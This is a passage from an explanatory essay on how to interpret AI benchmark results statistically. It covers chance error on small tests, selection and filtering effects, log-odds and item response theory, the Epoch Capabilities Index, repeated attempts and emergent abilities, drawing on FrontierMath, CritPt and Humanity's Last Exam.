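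Artificial Analysis runs each of 70 challenges in the revised CritPt five times. If it did the same on the original, these scores correspond to 125, 124 and 115 correct answers out of 350. The first two settings then differ by one answer, which is no reason to think that reasoning beyond "Xhigh" makes the model worse.

The ten-answer gap to "High" may also be due to chance. Suppose the model has a 50% chance of solving each challenge in 40% of the set, and always or never solves each of the others. The standard error of the difference between two settings on these 70 challenges is then 2.4 points, so a gap of 2.9 points is only 1.2 standard errors. Under the same assumptions, if all three settings were equally good, the highest of the three scores would be about 1.4 points too high on average. OpenAI reports the highest score at any reasoning effort, which inflates its results in the same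 way.

Picking the configuration with the highest score can still be sensible, even though that score is inflated. *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise* (2026) describes an experiment that repeatedly picked the best of eight model configurations by their accuracy on 64 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. The winner's score was on average 3.1 points above its true accuracy, but that true accuracy was only 0.4 points below the best configuration's.

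A company can use one set of runs to choose a setting and report the score from new runs. That removes the luck in the model's answers. To remove any luck in how well the setting suits the questions, the company would also have to use new questions.

### Why a non-significant gain can still be real

Chance could plausibly have produced a non-significant difference, but so could a real improvement. Suppose a new model has a true accuracy of 20%, up from the old model's 10%, and still solves every problem the old model solved. On a 48-problem benchmark, it would have only a 35% chance of solving the six or more additional problems needed for a significant difference.

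A confidence interval for the difference is more informative than the word "non-significant". If GPT-5 Pro and Deep Think differed on seven problems, the most their totals allow, a rough 95% interval runs from 9 points in Deep Think's favour to 13 points in GPT-5 Pro's. The test therefore provides very little evidence about which model is better, or by how much.

This interval uses the bell-curve approximation, and Bowyer and colleagues found in simulations that such intervals for paired differences are too narrow on small tests. They recommend Bayesian intervals, and the same method can be used to calculate the probability that one model is better. For scores of six and five out of 48, a simple Bayesian calculation that treats the two results as independent gives a probability of roughly 60% that GPT-5 Pro is better. That is more useful than "not significant", though it assumes every accuracy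 was equally likely before the test.

*Memory Canonicalization* (2026), a study of how AI systems' stored memories change between models, shows how to report a difference that is not statistically significant. One intervention changed the main measure by 0.009 on 172 items, but the study could reliably detect only changes of about 0.033 or more, three to four times the observed change. The paper therefore reports that its data fit a small real effect at least as well as no effect, and estimates that telling them apart would take 10 to 15 times as many items.

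*JudgeSense* (2026), which measures how much prompt wording affects language models that grade other models' answers, had to withdraw a conclusion of this kind. An earlier version tested three models from one company and reported no meaningful effect on judgments of factual accuracy, but a larger version with 24 models did not support this. Only four of the 24 estimates were small enough to count as negligible, and at least 10 comparisons had too little data to detect an effect of the size observed.

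To show that two models are about equally good, a tester needs an interval narrow enough to exclude any difference that would matter. Tier 4 has too few problems for this unless the models solve almost exactly the same ones.

### Combining several benchmarks

Several small tests can together show a gain that none of them could show alone. Suppose an evaluator compares a new model with an old one on three benchmarks, and the questions that only one of them solves split 3–0, 4–1 and 3–0 in the new model's favour. The *p*-values are 0.25, 0.375 and 0.25. The combined split is 10–1, which has a *p*-value of 0.012.

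This gives the same weight to every question that separates the models, so a long benchmark can dominate the result. Wang suggests dividing the difference on each benchmark by its standard error to get a *z*-score. With equal weights, the combined *z*-score is the sum of the individual ones divided by the square root of the number of benchmarks. For three *z*-scores of 1.2, 1.5 and 1.1, this is 3.8/√3, or 2.2, which is above the usual threshold of 1.96 even though none of the three is.

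Simply averaging the percentages works less well. A benchmark with 100 questions is much noisier than one with 10,000, and Wang warns that averaging the two can be worse than using the larger one alone.

Both methods assume that the benchmarks provide separate evidence and that the tester chose them before seeing the results. A company that tests its model on ten benchmarks and combines the best three is selecting for luck again. Wang's method also relies on the bell-curve approximation, which Wang recommends only for tests with more than about 100 questions. Adding up the splits is therefore safer for tests as short as Tier 4 and CritPt.

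Published indexes combine benchmarks to summarise a model's overall ability. The Artificial Analysis index is a weighted average of nine evaluations. The 40-challenge hard subset of the revised CritPt has a 10% weight, so solving one more of those challenges in every run raises a model's index by only a quarter of a point.

A combined score can also hide differences between fields. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI in math* put GPT-6 Astra at 166 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, 2 points ahead of Claude Fable 5.1. But Fable 5.1 led 167 to 164 on the software engineering version of the index. A company choosing a model for programming would learn more from the second comparison if the 3-point gap is larger than chance would explain.

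## Does a rise from near zero show progress?

Phan and colleagues warned in Humanity's Last Exam that "small inflections close to zero accuracy are not strongly indicative of progress." They had filtered out questions that models answered correctly, yet the same models solved some of the remaining ones when tested again. A rise of a few points could therefore come from how the test was built.

Since then, the best score on the benchmark has risen from 8% to about 55%, and scores on FrontierMath's Tier 4 and CritPt have also risen a lot. These gains don't refute the warning, which was about how much we can conclude from a small rise when it first appears.

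### How a score can rise when the model hasn't changed

Suppose an organiser has 1,000 candidate questions. A model has a 50% chance of solving each of 100 of them and no chance of solving the other 900. The organiser gives the model one attempt at each question and removes the ones it solves:

1. The model solves about 50 of the 100 questions that are within its reach, and the organiser removes them.
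2. Of the 950 questions left, 50 are still within the model's reach. It failed them only through bad luck.
3. When the organiser tests the model again, it solves about half of those 50. Its score is 25/950, or 2.6%.

By construction, the model had scored 0% on these 950 questions the first time. It now scores 2.6% with no change in ability.

When people select cases for an extreme result that was partly luck, the next result is usually closer to the average, because the luck doesn't repeat. Statisticians call this regression toward the mean. The winner's curse is the same effect at the top of the scale, where a record score tends to fall when the winner takes a new test.

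If *r* is the model's solve rate on a question, its expected score after one round of filtering is

mean of *r*(1 − *r*) / mean of (1 − *r*)

with both means taken over all the candidates. The top line is the mean within-item variance from the earlier discussion of repeated runs. A model that always or never solves each question would score zero again, and an inconsistent model recovers the most. A second round of filtering in the example would cut the expected score to about 1.4%, and further rounds would keep roughly halving it.

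Humanity's Last Exam used six models to filter questions, so a question that several of them could answer was less likely to survive. But other parts of the process pushed scores back up. Human reviewers edited questions after the models had answered them incorrectly, and the reviewers were told that models often get a question right once its mathematical formatting is improved. The organisers also changed the grader from GPT-4o during filtering to o3-mini for the published results, so an answer that GPT-4o had wrongly rejected could later count as correct.

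The fair starting point for measuring later gains is a model's score when retested on the finished benchmark. When retested, o1 scored 8.0%, and its rise from zero to that score does not show progress.

### Why new models have an advantage

Retesting removes the bad luck, but the filter still removes every question its own models can reliably solve. Suppose two equally good models each solve 600 of the 1,000 candidates every time, and 540 of these are the same questions. If the organiser filters with the first model, 400 questions remain, of which the first model solves none and the second solves 60, or 15%. If the second model came out a few months later, its score would look like a breakthrough.

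Multiple-choice questions add to the advantage. In the earlier example, all six filter models guess independently on five-option questions, and a question stays if at most one model guesses right. Each model will have guessed right on only 10% of the questions that stay. If it gives the same answers when retested, it scores 10% on them again, while a new model that guesses at random scores 20%. Multiple-choice questions make up 24% of the benchmark, so guessing alone puts the new model 2.4 points ahead overall.

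Random guessing on the multiple-choice questions alone could earn up to 4.8% overall, yet four of the eight models in the paper's main results scored less than that. Grok 2 was one of the four, even though it had not been used to filter the questions. Models probably tend to choose the same tempting wrong options.

The early leaderboards give mixed evidence about the size of the advantage. In Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Text Only)* (2025), o1-mini, one of the filter models, scored 4.1%. Llama 3.2 90B, an open-weight Meta model generally weaker at mathematics and science, scored 5.5%. The difference is a little larger than chance would usually produce. But DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model roughly comparable to o1 and also not a filter, scored 8.5% on the text-only questions against 7.8% for o1, a gap well within chance error.

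Even with a larger test, a rise from near zero could mean that the new model is better or merely that it wasn't used to filter the questions. With 2,500 questions, a rise of 2 or 3 points is usually statistically significant, but significance only shows that the rise is unlikely to be luck.

### What happened to the scores

The table gives the best available scores at several stages. For CritPt, the 9.1% comes from an independent evaluation reported by The Decoder.

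| Benchmark | Early score | Later scores | Latest best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 8.0% (o1, early 2025) | 18.8% (April 2025) | 54.8% without tools; 65.0% with tools (Claude Fable 5.1) |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | About 5% (July 2025) | 12.5% (GPT-5 Pro, late 2025); 38% (GPT-5.4 Pro, early 2026) | 97.6% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |
| CritPt | 4.0% (GPT-5, September 2025) | 9.1% (Gemini 3 Pro, late 2025); 30.6% (GPT-5.5 Pro, 2026) | 35.7% (Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026) |

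The April 2025 figure for Humanity's Last Exam is from Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Preview)* (2025), which used a slightly earlier set of questions. The 54.8%, which has a margin of 1.9 points, is from Scale AI's current leaderboard for the final test by Phan and colleagues. Artificial Analysis runs the same test independently and got a similar 55.5% for Claude Fable 5. The 65.0% is from OpenAI's comparison of models that could use tools, in which GPT-6 Astra scored 57.2%.

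The filter can't explain a rise of more than 40 points. An unknown part of that rise may come from models having learned the public questions.

The early Tier 4 figure comes from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026). In *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*, Wolf (2025) reports 6.3% for the best model, o4-mini, and 0% for most other leading models. QbitAI's figure and Wolf's 6.3% each amount to two or three problems out of 48.

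Epoch AI corrected the answer key in June 2026, which accounts for part of the rise since then. At least 29 of the original 48 private problems were sound. Three correct answers would therefore be at most about 10% of the sound problems, and GPT-5.4 Pro's 18 would be at most 62%. The new key could explain up to half of the jump from GPT-5.4 Pro's 38% to the 88% that Claude Fable 5 scored in June. Over the whole period, the score on sound problems still rose from about 10% or less to 98%.

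CritPt's score history is the easiest to interpret. Artificial Analysis still runs the original 70 challenges without an agent harness, much as in the first tests of GPT-5 without tools. It also still uses the original answer key, so any errors in the key probably make the latest score too low. A rise from 4.0% to 35.7% is equivalent to solving 25 challenges instead of about three.

### Were the first few points a signal?

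At the time, the first gains were too small to be much evidence of progress. Gemini 3 Pro's 9.1% on CritPt was 5 points above GPT-5's score, but a score near 9% on 70 challenges has a standard error of about 3 points. On Tier 4, GPT-5 Pro solved three more problems than o4-mini, but a lead must be at least six problems to be statistically significant.

Large gains followed in both cases, but they may not show that the early movement was a signal, partly because people mostly discuss benchmarks whose scores went up. If scores on a benchmark rise by 3 points and then stay there, testers lose interest and few people write about it.

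Suppose there are 100 new benchmarks with scores near zero. On 60 of them, models later make large gains, and on the other 40 they don't. An early rise of a few points occurs on 54 of the first 60. How much this helps a forecaster depends on how often it also occurs on the other 40:

- If it occurs on 24 of them, 54 of the 78 benchmarks with an early rise go on to large gains. Seeing an early rise increases the chance of a large gain only from 60% to 69%.
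- If it occurs on four of them, the share is 54 out of 58, and the chance increases to 93%.

Humanity's Last Exam, Tier 4 and CritPt all belong to the group with large gains. We can't tell from them how often an early rise isn't followed by large gains, so we can't tell which of these cases is closer to the truth.

A forecaster could also have predicted the large gains without looking at the early ones. In the same paper as their warning, Phan and colleagues wrote that models could plausibly exceed 50% by the end of 2025, because scores on earlier benchmarks had quickly gone from near zero to near perfect. Their date was probably too early, since the best model in Zhai and colleagues' 2026 audit scored 40% on the original questions. But they were right about the direction, and right to rely on the record of other benchmarks instead of a few points on their own benchmark.

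People who took the low scores as a sign that success was far away made a worse mistake. QbitAI reports that the mathematician Terence Tao thought the hardest of FrontierMath's original problems might resist AI for several years, and that Epoch AI wrote on its page of sample problems that some might go unsolved by AI for decades. AI systems solved every Tier 4 problem at least once within 14 months of the tier's launch.

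Scores on a new research-level benchmark will therefore probably rise a lot, whether or not they have started to move. A gain of the first few points should change that forecast only slightly, unless there is other evidence that the gain is real.

### Does the model solve the same questions again?

One way to get such evidence is to run the model again and see whether it solves the same problems. GPT-5 Pro solved six of the 48 Tier 4 problems in each of two runs, and four were the same both times. If the second six had been chosen at random from the 48, an overlap of four or more would happen only about once in a thousand tries. So although 12.5% is an imprecise score, GPT-5 Pro clearly had the ability to solve certain problems. Epoch AI reports that one of the four was a problem no other model had solved.

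Different models also tend to solve the same problems. By October 2025, Epoch AI had sorted its runs on FrontierMath's Tiers 1–3 into six groups, mostly by model. Of the 165 problems solved at least once, 140 had been solved in two or more groups. If correct answers were mostly flukes, they would be spread much more widely across the problems.

Epoch AI suggests checking whether a new model's gains come from problems that some model had solved before, which would mean models have become more reliable. If many of the gains come from problems no model had solved, models can do something new.

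Tier 4 has examples of both. Models had solved nine of its problems by late 2025, or ten after a later grading correction. GPT-5.2 Pro then solved 15 in one run, so at least five of those were newly solved. GPT-5.4 Pro raised the record to 18, but Epoch AI reports that only one of those was a problem no model had solved before, the one with the 2011 preprint. GPT-5.4 Pro therefore mostly solved in a single run problems that earlier models had solved between them.

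Counting the questions a model solves at least once works only if guessing almost never succeeds. On a multiple-choice question with five options, a model that guesses at random ten times will be right at least once 89% of the time, so a count for Humanity's Last Exam should exclude the multiple-choice questions.

### Does the gain appear where there was no filter?

An organiser can check for filtering effects by setting aside a random sample of candidate questions before applying the filter. In the first example, the model would average 5% on the unfiltered sample however many times it took the test, so its apparent rise from 0% to 2.6% would disappear. In the example with two equally good models, both would score 60%.

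Without such a sample, the next best check is a benchmark whose questions were selected differently. CritPt's questions did not have to be ones that a particular model failed, so the explanation for an early rise on Humanity's Last Exam doesn't apply to a rise on CritPt. GPT-6 Astra, which set a record on Tier 4, also scored a record 170 on Epoch AI's index of mathematical ability. The index is only partly independent evidence, because it probably includes FrontierMath results.

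A model that was not used to filter the questions can also serve as a comparison. On the text-only questions of Humanity's Last Exam, o3-mini, which was not a filter model, scored 13.4%, almost 6 points more than o1. Some of that gap could have come from the advantage a new model has over those used as filters, but the scores by subject suggest otherwise.

| Subject, text-only questions | o1 (filter model) | DeepSeek-R1 (not a filter) | o3-mini (not a filter) |
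|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 7.4% | 9.1% | 18.6% |
| Physics | 6.9% | 5.4% | 15.3% |
| Chemistry | 10.0% | 5.0% | 9.0% |
| Humanities | 8.8% | 10.4% | 5.2% |

DeepSeek-R1 had the same advantage as o3-mini but beat o1 by less than 2 points in mathematics and did slightly worse in physics. Escaping the filter therefore probably added only a few points in these subjects, and most of o3-mini's lead in them was real. In chemistry and the humanities, o3-mini did no better than o1. This small early rise did show progress, but only in some subjects, which could not have been seen from the overall score alone.

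### Have experts read the solutions?

A correct final answer doesn't show how the model reached it, so someone has to read the work. According to QbitAI, models had solved three Tier 4 problems at launch, and all three solutions relied on correct assumptions that the models hadn't properly justified. The initial score of about 5% therefore overstated how much of the mathematics the models could do.

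The last Tier 4 problem to be solved gives the opposite result. Its author, Jay Pantone of Marquette University, said that AI systems had previously looked for numerical shortcuts, but that GPT-6 Astra's solution was quite close to his own. That similarity is much better evidence of mathematical ability than a one-problem increase in the score.

For its October 2026 round, First Proof had 30 expert reviewers meet for two days to grade the solutions. GPT-6 Astra and ProofCouncil each solved two more problems than in the previous round. The problems were new and may have been easier, and a gain of two problems out of ten is within chance error. But the reviewers' reports make each success credible. They also make a score of zero more informative. The reviewers found major errors in every solution from the system based on the open-weight model Kimi K3, so its zero can't be due to a faulty answer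 key or a strict answer format.

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), the newest benchmark with near-zero scores, uses Lean to check solutions to 68 unsolved problems. It tested five AI systems with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the problems (3%), and the other four systems solved none. Because every system attempted the same fixed list, the results include failures as well as successes.

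Astra's two solutions are real, but they don't show that it is better than the other systems, because a 2–0 split has a *p*-value of 0.5. Bloom chose the problems from those still open in August 2026, which excluded any that an AI system had already solved. Some of the rest may have remained open only because earlier attempts were unlucky. If the next model solves four of the 68, mathematicians will have at least two more results, but the rise from 3% to 6% could still be due to chance.

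## On what scale should a gain be reported?

A company can describe a rise from 3% to 6% as a gain of 3 points or as a doubling. Both are correct, but a doubling sounds much more impressive. The choice matters most when scores are near 0%, as they are on new benchmarks, or near 100%, as they eventually are on successful ones.

### Four descriptions of the same eight points

The table shows three 8-point gains in four ways. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a model that solves 2% of questions has odds of 2/98, or 0.020. At 10%, the odds are 10/90, or 0.111, which is 5.4 times as high.

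| Description | From 2% to 10% | From 50% to 58% | From 90% to 98% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in percentage points | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Ratio of scores | 5.0 | 1.16 | 1.09 |
| Share of failures removed | 8% | 16% | 80% |
| Ratio of odds | 5.4 | 1.4 | 5.4 |

A user can see from percentage points how many more questions out of 100 the new model will answer correctly, but not how much the model had to improve to get there. The three gains also look equal on this scale.

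The ratio of the new score to the old exaggerates gains when the old score is near zero. A model that goes from one correct answer to three on CritPt triples its score, while a model that starts at 90% can improve by at most about 11%. If the old score was zero, the ratio is undefined.

The share of failures removed is a useful measure when scores are high. Someone who has to find and fix a model's mistakes will care that there are now two per hundred instead of ten. But this measure is very sensitive to wrong answer keys. Suppose that 5% of the items have wrong keys that no model matches, and a model's score rises from 90% to 94%. The model seems to have removed 40% of its failures, but it has removed 80% of its failures on the items with correct keys.

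The ratio of odds treats success and failure alike. It equals the ratio of scores multiplied by the factor by which failures fell, so the first and last gains in the table come out the same. Its main drawback is that people read it as a ratio of chances. The two are nearly equal at low scores, but a model that goes from 50% to 90% has nine times the odds of success and only 1.8 times the chance. Lucky guesses at the bottom of the scale and wrong answer keys at the top also distort the ratio of odds.

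### Why log-odds are so uncertain near zero

Statisticians usually work with the logarithm of the odds, or log-odds, because multiplying the odds by a given factor always adds the same amount to the log-odds. Going from 2% to 10% or from 90% to 98% adds 1.69, while going from 50% to 58% adds 0.32.

If a model attempts each question once, the standard error of its log-odds is approximately

standard error = √(1/number correct + 1/number wrong)

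For one correct answer out of 50, the standard error of the log-odds is √(1/1 + 1/49), or about 1.0. The usual 95% interval runs from about one-seventh of the estimated odds to about seven times the estimated odds, which corresponds to accuracies from 0.3% to 13%. For 25 correct answers out of 50, the standard error is 0.28.

Suppose an old model solves one of 50 questions and a new one solves five, the first gain in the table. If we treat the two scores as coming from separate sets of questions, the 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.6 to 48, so the new model could be somewhat worse than the old one or far better. For a gain from 25 to 29 correct answers, the interval is 0.6 to 3.0.

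Gains from low scores appear more precise when measured in percentage points. The margin of error is about 9 points either way for the gain from one to five correct answers, and about 19 for the gain from 25 to 29. But when accuracy is low, small differences in it are large differences in its log-odds, so a test can estimate the accuracy fairly precisely and still leave the log-odds very uncertain.

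A score of zero has no finite log-odds. A common remedy is to add half an answer to both the correct and the wrong totals before calculating. A rise from zero to five out of 50 then becomes a 12-fold rise in the odds. Adding a tenth of an answer instead makes it a 57-fold rise. We can't tell from the data which is right, so for a rise from zero it is better to give the counts.

### Item response theory

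The case for using log-odds anyway comes from *item response theory*, a method that test designers developed to compare students who had taken different exams. It gives each item a difficulty and each test-taker an ability, both on the same scale. The chance that a model solves an item depends only on the gap between the two:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(ability − difficulty))

This is called a logistic function, and it means that the log-odds of success equal the model's ability minus the item's difficulty. A model whose ability matches an item's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. The chance is 73% if the model's ability is one unit higher and 27% if it is one unit lower.

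Software estimates abilities and difficulties, which nobody can observe directly, by finding the values that best fit the results. An item that few models solve gets a high difficulty, and a model that solves such items gets a high ability. The predictions depend only on the differences between abilities and difficulties, so the zero point is arbitrary.

Now suppose each new model is one unit better than the last, and every item on a test has a difficulty of 5.

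| Ability | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 2% | 5% | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% | 95% | 98% |
| Gain in points | – | 3 | 7 | 15 | 23 | 23 | 15 | 7 | 3 |

The models improve steadily, but the score rises slowly at first, then steeply, and then levels off. A forecaster who extended the first gain of 3 points in a straight line would predict 14% for the fifth model, which actually scores 50%.

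The curve is more gradual when the items differ in difficulty, because models solve the easy items well before the hard ones. If half the items had a difficulty of 3 and the other half 7, the steepest gains would be about 13 points instead of 23.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Item response theory can also compare models that never took the same test. Suppose model A scores 73% on an easy test, model B scores 95% on the easy test and 12% on a hard one, and model C scores 50% on the hard test. A is 1 unit above the easy test's difficulty and B is 3 units above it, so B is 2 units better than A. B is 2 units below the hard test's difficulty and C is level with it, so C is 2 units better than B and 4 units better than A.

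The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) does this on a large scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) introduced the approach as a way to forecast capabilities, estimate how fast algorithms improve and detect sudden accelerations in AI progress. Instead of modelling individual items, it gives each benchmark a single difficulty and a slope. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + *e*^−slope × (capability − difficulty))

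The scale fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The slope determines how quickly scores rise as models improve. Epoch AI compares WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning tasks, with the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI. Both have a difficulty of 145.4.

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
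| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | About 35 | About 13 |

A 10-point gain in ECI multiplies the odds by *e*^0.8, or 2.2, on WeirdML and by *e*^2.1, or 8.2, on ARC-AGI. Odds ratios from different benchmarks are therefore not comparable, even when the underlying improvement is the same.

FrontierMath scores rose slowly at first, as the theory predicts. In Epoch AI's 2025 data, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with an ECI of 130, scored 1% on Tiers 1–3. Models with ECIs of 139 to 141 scored 3% to 11%, and GPT-5, with an ECI of 150, scored 25% at medium effort. The second 10 points of ECI added more to the score than the first. But the fit was loose, since Gemini 2.5 Pro had an ECI of 146 and scored 10%, while GPT-5 mini had an ECI of 144 and scored 20%.

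### What the index assumes

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is based on the assumption that one number can summarise a model's ability. This works less well for specialised models, which Epoch AI acknowledges can get a low ECI despite being very capable in their field. Epoch AI also calculates separate values for fields such as mathematics. A model with a mathematics value of 160 and a general ECI of 155 does as well on mathematics benchmarks as expected of a model with a general ECI of 160.

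Another assumption is that every benchmark's scores follow a logistic curve. If the curves for hard benchmarks had a different shape from those for easy ones, a point near the top of the scale could represent a larger or smaller improvement than a point near the bottom, and steady progress could look like acceleration. The assumption is hard to check because several S-shaped curves fit noisy scores about equally well.

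Extreme scores are a problem here too. Epoch AI raises any score below 0.1% to 0.1% and lowers any score above 99.9% to 99.9%, because its statistical model can't handle scores of exactly 0% or 100%. A perfect score therefore has log-odds of 6.9, but would have log-odds of 4.6 if the upper limit were 99%. On a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope, that difference would raise the capability implied by a perfect score alone by 11 points. Scores on other benchmarks reduce the effect, but Tim H (2026) reports in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the choice of limit still matters. Epoch includes only models with at least four scores between 10% and 90%, which excludes models with almost nothing but extreme scores.

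The index also inherits the weaknesses of its benchmarks. Epoch AI notes that developers can tune models to do well on particular tests, and that makers of open-weight models seem to do this more. A model's index value can also shift when new data arrive, even if its own scores haven't changed.

In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led the index with 166 points, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol with 162 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). In November, Epoch AI reported a record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, above the trend for reasoning models before Astra. Epoch AI changed its statistical method in 2026 to estimate uncertainty better (Barry, 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*). Anyone who wants the exact gap between two models should therefore take both values from the same edition of the index.

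In theory, 10 points represent the same improvement anywhere on the scale, but they may not have the same practical effect. When the index launched, Epoch AI found that 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon, the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person. No score marks the point at which a model can do a given job. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested the two models at the top of the index and four others on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard expected of an employee.

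### What happens when a model tries 32 times

A model's score can also rise because it gets more attempts. Some earlier evidence suggested that pass@N, the share of questions solved at least once in *N* attempts, grows in proportion to the logarithm of *N*, so each doubling of *N* adds the same number of points. If that pattern held, a model with enough attempts would solve every question. In October 2025, Epoch AI tested this with 32 runs of GPT-5 on the 290 private problems in FrontierMath's Tiers 1–3.

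| Attempts per problem | Solved at least once | Share | Gain from doubling, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85 | 29% | – |
| 2 | 101 | 35% | 5.4 |
| 4 | 114 | 39% | 4.5 |
| 8 | 123 | 43% | 3.3 |
| 16 | 130 | 45% | 2.1 |
| 32 | 134 | 46% | 1.5 |

Each doubling of the number of runs added less than the one before. By extrapolation, another 32 runs would add about half a point, and the total would level off below 50%. ChatGPT Agent showed the same pattern. It went from 27% in one run to 49% in 16, and the gain per doubling shrank from 6.9 points to 4.0.

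The table also shows that GPT-5 tended to solve the same problems each time. Two runs solved about 85 problems each and 101 different problems between them, so both solved about 69 of the same ones. When GPT-5 solved a problem once, it therefore had about an 81% chance of solving it again. If it had a 29% chance on every problem, two runs would have solved half of them, and 32 would have solved practically all.

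The levelling off doesn't prove that the remaining problems were impossible for GPT-5. Epoch AI gives the example of a problem with ten steps, each of which the model gets right half the time. Its chance of solving the whole problem is 1 in 1,024, and it would need 709 attempts for an even chance of solving it once. If the ten unsolved problems that GPT-5 tried another 100 times each had all been like this, there would still have been about a 38% chance that all 1,000 attempts failed.

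### More reliable, or able to do more?

The experiment helps to distinguish greater reliability on problems that models had already solved at least once from solutions to problems that no model had solved. If a new version of GPT-5 always solved the 134 problems that GPT-5 had solved at least once, and no others, its score would rise from 29% to 46%.

Together, the runs Epoch AI had recorded from all models had solved 165 problems, or 57%. A model that solved only these problems, however reliably, could score no higher than 57%. A model that scored 70% on the same problems and answer key would have solved 203, including at least 38 that no recorded run had solved.

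A researcher who can't easily check answers may benefit more from improved reliability than from a few newly solved problems. But newly solved problems are better evidence that a model can solve a wider range of problems.

The count of new solutions depends on how many runs came before. After one run of GPT-5, a second run of the same model solved about 16 problems that the first had missed, so 16 "new" solutions could appear without any improvement. After 32 runs, another 32 would be expected to add only one or two, so five new solutions in a single run of another model would be much stronger evidence of improvement. The count also requires an unchanged answer key, since correcting a wrong answer can turn an "unsolved" problem into an easy one.

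### Do sudden jumps come from the scoring?

Wei and colleagues (2022) reported that some abilities were absent in small language models and appeared abruptly in larger ones, and they called these abilities emergent. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued that many of these jumps came from the way researchers had scored the answers. Accuracy stayed near zero and then rose sharply when a model had to get every digit of a sum right, but the same models improved smoothly when the score measured how far the answer was from the correct one.

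The effect is easy to reproduce with a ten-step problem that earns a point only if every step is right.

| Accuracy on each step | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of solving the whole problem | 0.1% | 0.6% | 2.8% | 10.7% | 34.9% |

Accuracy on individual steps rises 10 points from each column to the next, but the score rises half a point between the first two columns and 24 points between the last two. Using odds doesn't remove this mismatch. Between the last two columns, the odds of getting a step right rise 2.25-fold, while the odds of solving the whole problem rise about 4.5-fold.

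Wei replied that people often want the exact answer, and that a sum with one wrong digit is still wrong. Later work also found some jumps that the scoring rule couldn't explain. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found that performance on certain tasks rose above guessing only once a model had become good enough at predicting text, even when the scoring rule gave credit for partial improvement.

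These positions can be reconciled. A sudden rise in score on an all-or-nothing benchmark such as FrontierMath is weak evidence that the model's underlying skill rose suddenly. The model may still have suddenly become more useful, because a physicist can't do much with a calculation that contains a wrong step.

### What CritPt's checkpoints add

A benchmark that gives credit for parts of a problem, as CritPt does with its checkpoints, can detect progress before models get the final answers right. The table gives results from Zhu and colleagues for six models that had no tools and relied on their own earlier checkpoint answers.

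| Model | Correct answers to full challenges, out of 350 | Score on full challenges | Score on checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 14 | 4.0% | 14.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6 | 1.7% | 7.4% |
| o3 | 4 | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4 | 1.1% | 2.8% |
| o4-mini | 2 | 0.6% | 5.8% |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0.0% | 1.8% |

GPT-5 solved 3.5 times as many full challenges as o3, but that ratio comes from 14 correct answers against four. On the checkpoints, GPT-5 had about 135 correct answers against o3's 68, so the ratio of 2 depends much less on luck. Gemini 2.5 Flash was slightly ahead of o4-mini on the full challenges, but o4-mini scored twice as high on the checkpoints. Zhu and colleagues warn that even on the checkpoints, small differences between scores below 3% may be noise.

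Partial results can show what kind of gain a tool brings. Adding web search to GPT-5's code tool raised the model's average checkpoint score from 18.7% to 20.8%, but the share of checkpoints it solved in at least four of five runs stayed at 15.0%. Search therefore increased the number of correct answers but not the number of checkpoints a physicist could count on the model to solve.

A checkpoint score can't replace the main score, because an expert has already done part of the research by dividing the project into manageable questions.

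### A short way to report a gain

A report of a gain should first give both scores as counts and percentages, and the gain in percentage points. If neither score is zero, it can add the odds ratio with a confidence interval, which helps readers compare gains from different starting scores on the same benchmark. It should then say how many of the newly solved problems earlier models had solved at least once, and in how many runs. If the benchmark gives partial credit, the report should include those scores too.

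A few sentences are enough to report a gain on a benchmark of 290 problems without partial credit: "With the same scaffold and answer key, the old model solved 6 problems (2%) and the new one solved 29 (10%), a gain of 8 percentage points. The odds of success rose 5.3-fold (95% interval: 2 to 13). Earlier models had solved 19 of the 29 at least once in 32 runs each, and no earlier model had solved the other 10."

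## What does a high score say about the ability to do research?

Phan and colleagues caution in Humanity's Last Exam that a high score would show expert-level performance on closed questions, but would not by itself show that a model could do research on its own. The same is true of FrontierMath, CritPt and First Proof. On all of these benchmarks, someone else has already chosen and solved the question, and a script or a referee can check the result. Researchers often start without any of these advantages.

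Testers can remove some of the advantages by asking for a full proof instead of a short answer, or by posing an unsolved problem. GPT-6 Astra has taken tests of both kinds. *OpenProblemBench* (2026) has 82 unsolved problems in mathematics and theoretical physics, and evaluators judge each attempt without a reference solution. Astra's average solve rate was 14%, and every other system's was below 8%.

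| Test | Has someone solved the problems? | What the model submits | Astra's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Yes | A short answer | 40 of 41 (98%) |
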